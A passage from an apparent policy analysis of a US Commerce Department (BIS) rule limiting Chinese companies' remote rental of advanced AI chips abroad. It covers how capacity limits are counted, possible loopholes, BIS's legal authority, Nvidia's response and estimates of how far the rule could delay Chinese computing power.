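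BIS also does not need to know whether the customer is training a model or running one, which avoids much of the trouble that training-compute counts have with inference. But aggregate TPP, like the chip rating, ignores memory. If each chip runs the 70 GB model from the discussion of the H20 and conversations fill the rest of its memory, 758 H200s could generate about 1.8 million tokens a second at peak memory speed, or nearly 160 million 1,000-token answers a day. The same number of H100s, with the same aggregate TPP, could generate about 320,000 tokens a second.

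H20s don't count towards the limit, because they fall outside entry 3A090. Graphics cards that need no licence don't count either. A data centre in Thailand could in principle offer a Chinese company 50,000 H20s, with a combined rating of 118 million. On the day BIS announced the rule, President Trump said that selling the less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

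### Separate customers, and chips inside the United States

Suppose 20 unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 50 H200s in the same building. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, or about 0.8 million for each start-up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule is unclear about whether the start-ups' chips should be added together.

The law firms paraphrase the limit differently. National Law Review writes of access for "companies" from the restricted countries, which suggests a single total for all of them, while Katten writes of access for "a" company, which suggests a separate total for each. If officials add the customers together, a start-up that rents eight chips could put a data centre over the limit. If they count each customer separately, a data centre could rent 700 H200s to each of 100 Chinese companies, 70,000 chips in all, and its supplier would need no licence under the new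 section.

An operator is safer assuming a combined total for all companies. A combined total also suits a government worried about how much AI China can run, while a separate total for each company would suit one concerned mainly with large training runs, because unrelated start-ups are unlikely to train a model together. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists how BIS adds up capacity among the main points for industry to raise.

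One company could also rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of about 7,500 H200s. Chips spread over ten sites would be poorly suited to one large pre-training run, but they would work well for serving customers or running many small experiments.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because it restricts only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company can therefore still rent thousands of H200s in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects officials to deal with this, and lists large rentals in Virginia among the ways Chinese laboratories might replace the computing power they lose.

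American officials can watch a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, and a court can order the Virginia one to stop serving a customer. But a customer can train a model on the rented chips and send it abroad as a file, now that entry 4E091 is gone.

### What happens to existing customers

Data centres that already provided a significant amount of computing power to restricted companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule starts, or "face future export restrictions". ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about 100 more applications a year because of the rule, and that BIS's processing times have risen steeply in recent years, so an operator could apply on the first day and still miss the deadline.

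This provision is also vague. BIS did not define a "significant" amount, although WilmerHale thinks officials probably mean 12 million TPP. BIS also did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully, signed its Chinese customer in 2024 and has changed nothing since has made no new export or transfer that would need a licence. It still has reason to worry about future restrictions, because it will want to buy newer chips.

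BIS states in the preamble that the November 2023 control has always covered sales to a data centre where a restricted company has remote use of more than half the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Both controls therefore apply, one based on the customer's share of the computing power and the other on the amount. The table applies them to a single Chinese customer renting H200s abroad.

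| Size of data centre | Chips the customer rents | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | New control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 (60%) | Licence needed | Below the limit |
| 10,000 | 500 (5%) | Not covered | Below the limit |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | Not covered | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 6,000 (60%) | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Many operators will say they could not have known about the results in the first column. National Law Review points out that the 2023 text restricted chips "for an entity" based in China without saying that this covered renting out the chips' computing power, and it mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

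### Does BIS have the authority?

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, says that BIS's earlier advice, that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, began with a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

BIS now attaches the restriction to the chip. The chip is subject to American rules that have long restricted what buyers may use such goods for, and renting it to a Chinese company is a use. This reasoning is strongest for new sales. A supplier that ships H200s to a data centre knowing they will serve Alibaba is in much the same position as one that ships parts knowing they will go into a Chinese supercomputer, and BIS has restricted those shipments since 2022.

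It is weaker for an operator that already owns its chips and signs a new tenant. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so the tenant receives only a service. WilmerHale sees this as an apparent expansion of BIS's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind all these controls.

BIS's conduct also supports the doubters, because it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to cloud services. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). An agency can ask for clearer powers without admitting that it has none, but the campaign for the bill is hard to reconcile with the claim that renting to Chinese companies had often been illegal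 since 2023.

The House passed the bill, but by mid-November it had been pending in the Senate for more than ten months, with about a month left before the Senate adjourned. Unless the Senate acts, a court may have to decide the question.

### How Nvidia responded

Nvidia had opposed the Diffusion Rule, but this time its reported steps were meant to protect itself and its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia warned buyers that the pending bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal risk. Nvidia also began requiring its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients and to join its system for tracking chips.

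The 51% requirement fits BIS's reading of the 2023 control because it keeps the Chinese share below half, but it does little to ensure compliance with the new limit. In a data centre with more than about 1,550 H200s, Chinese clients could use 49% of the chips, which meets Nvidia's condition, and still have over 12 million TPP in total.

### How much Chinese computing power it could remove

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. Its April estimate was more than a third, and it attributes the change to a new model. Among chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share is still about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In the standard case, these rented chips could perform 3.2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, enough for 32 training runs at the American states' threshold.

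ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative, and they rest partly on Epoch AI's tracking of data centres and on guesses about who the tenants are. By that count, the sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the tracked overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants, so officials could enforce most of the rule without inspecting data centres worldwide. Smaller or better hidden rentals would not appear in the count.

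The newsletter measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies reach a given level of computing power. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences officials grant, and how many companies get round it. Uncertainty about this share accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

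ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the large rentals it knows of, so most of the uncertainty is about how many licences officials will grant and how much companies will evade the rule. Officials approved about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If they licensed rentals at the same rate, the rule could stop three-quarters of them, causing a delay of eight months or more. If a third of the blocked capacity still reached Chinese companies, through intermediaries or a generous reading of the recommender exemption, the delay would fall to five to six months.

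ChinaTalk expects the effect on Chinese models to be smaller than the delay in hardware, because Chinese developers can copy published methods, distil American models or steal weights. The rule would cause a delay only if rentals would otherwise have kept growing. Before the rule, the research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that China's largest internet companies would double their leasing abroad by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

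Oracle had already dropped a deal in early November to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, after American officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, almost as much capacity as China's whole rented supply. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

ChinaTalk supports the rule and calls it a landmark, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. It reports that a week after the announcement, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Trump for looser limits on sales to China. Officials have not published the factors they will weigh in the case-by-case reviews, so they could grant most licences or hardly any without changing the rule.
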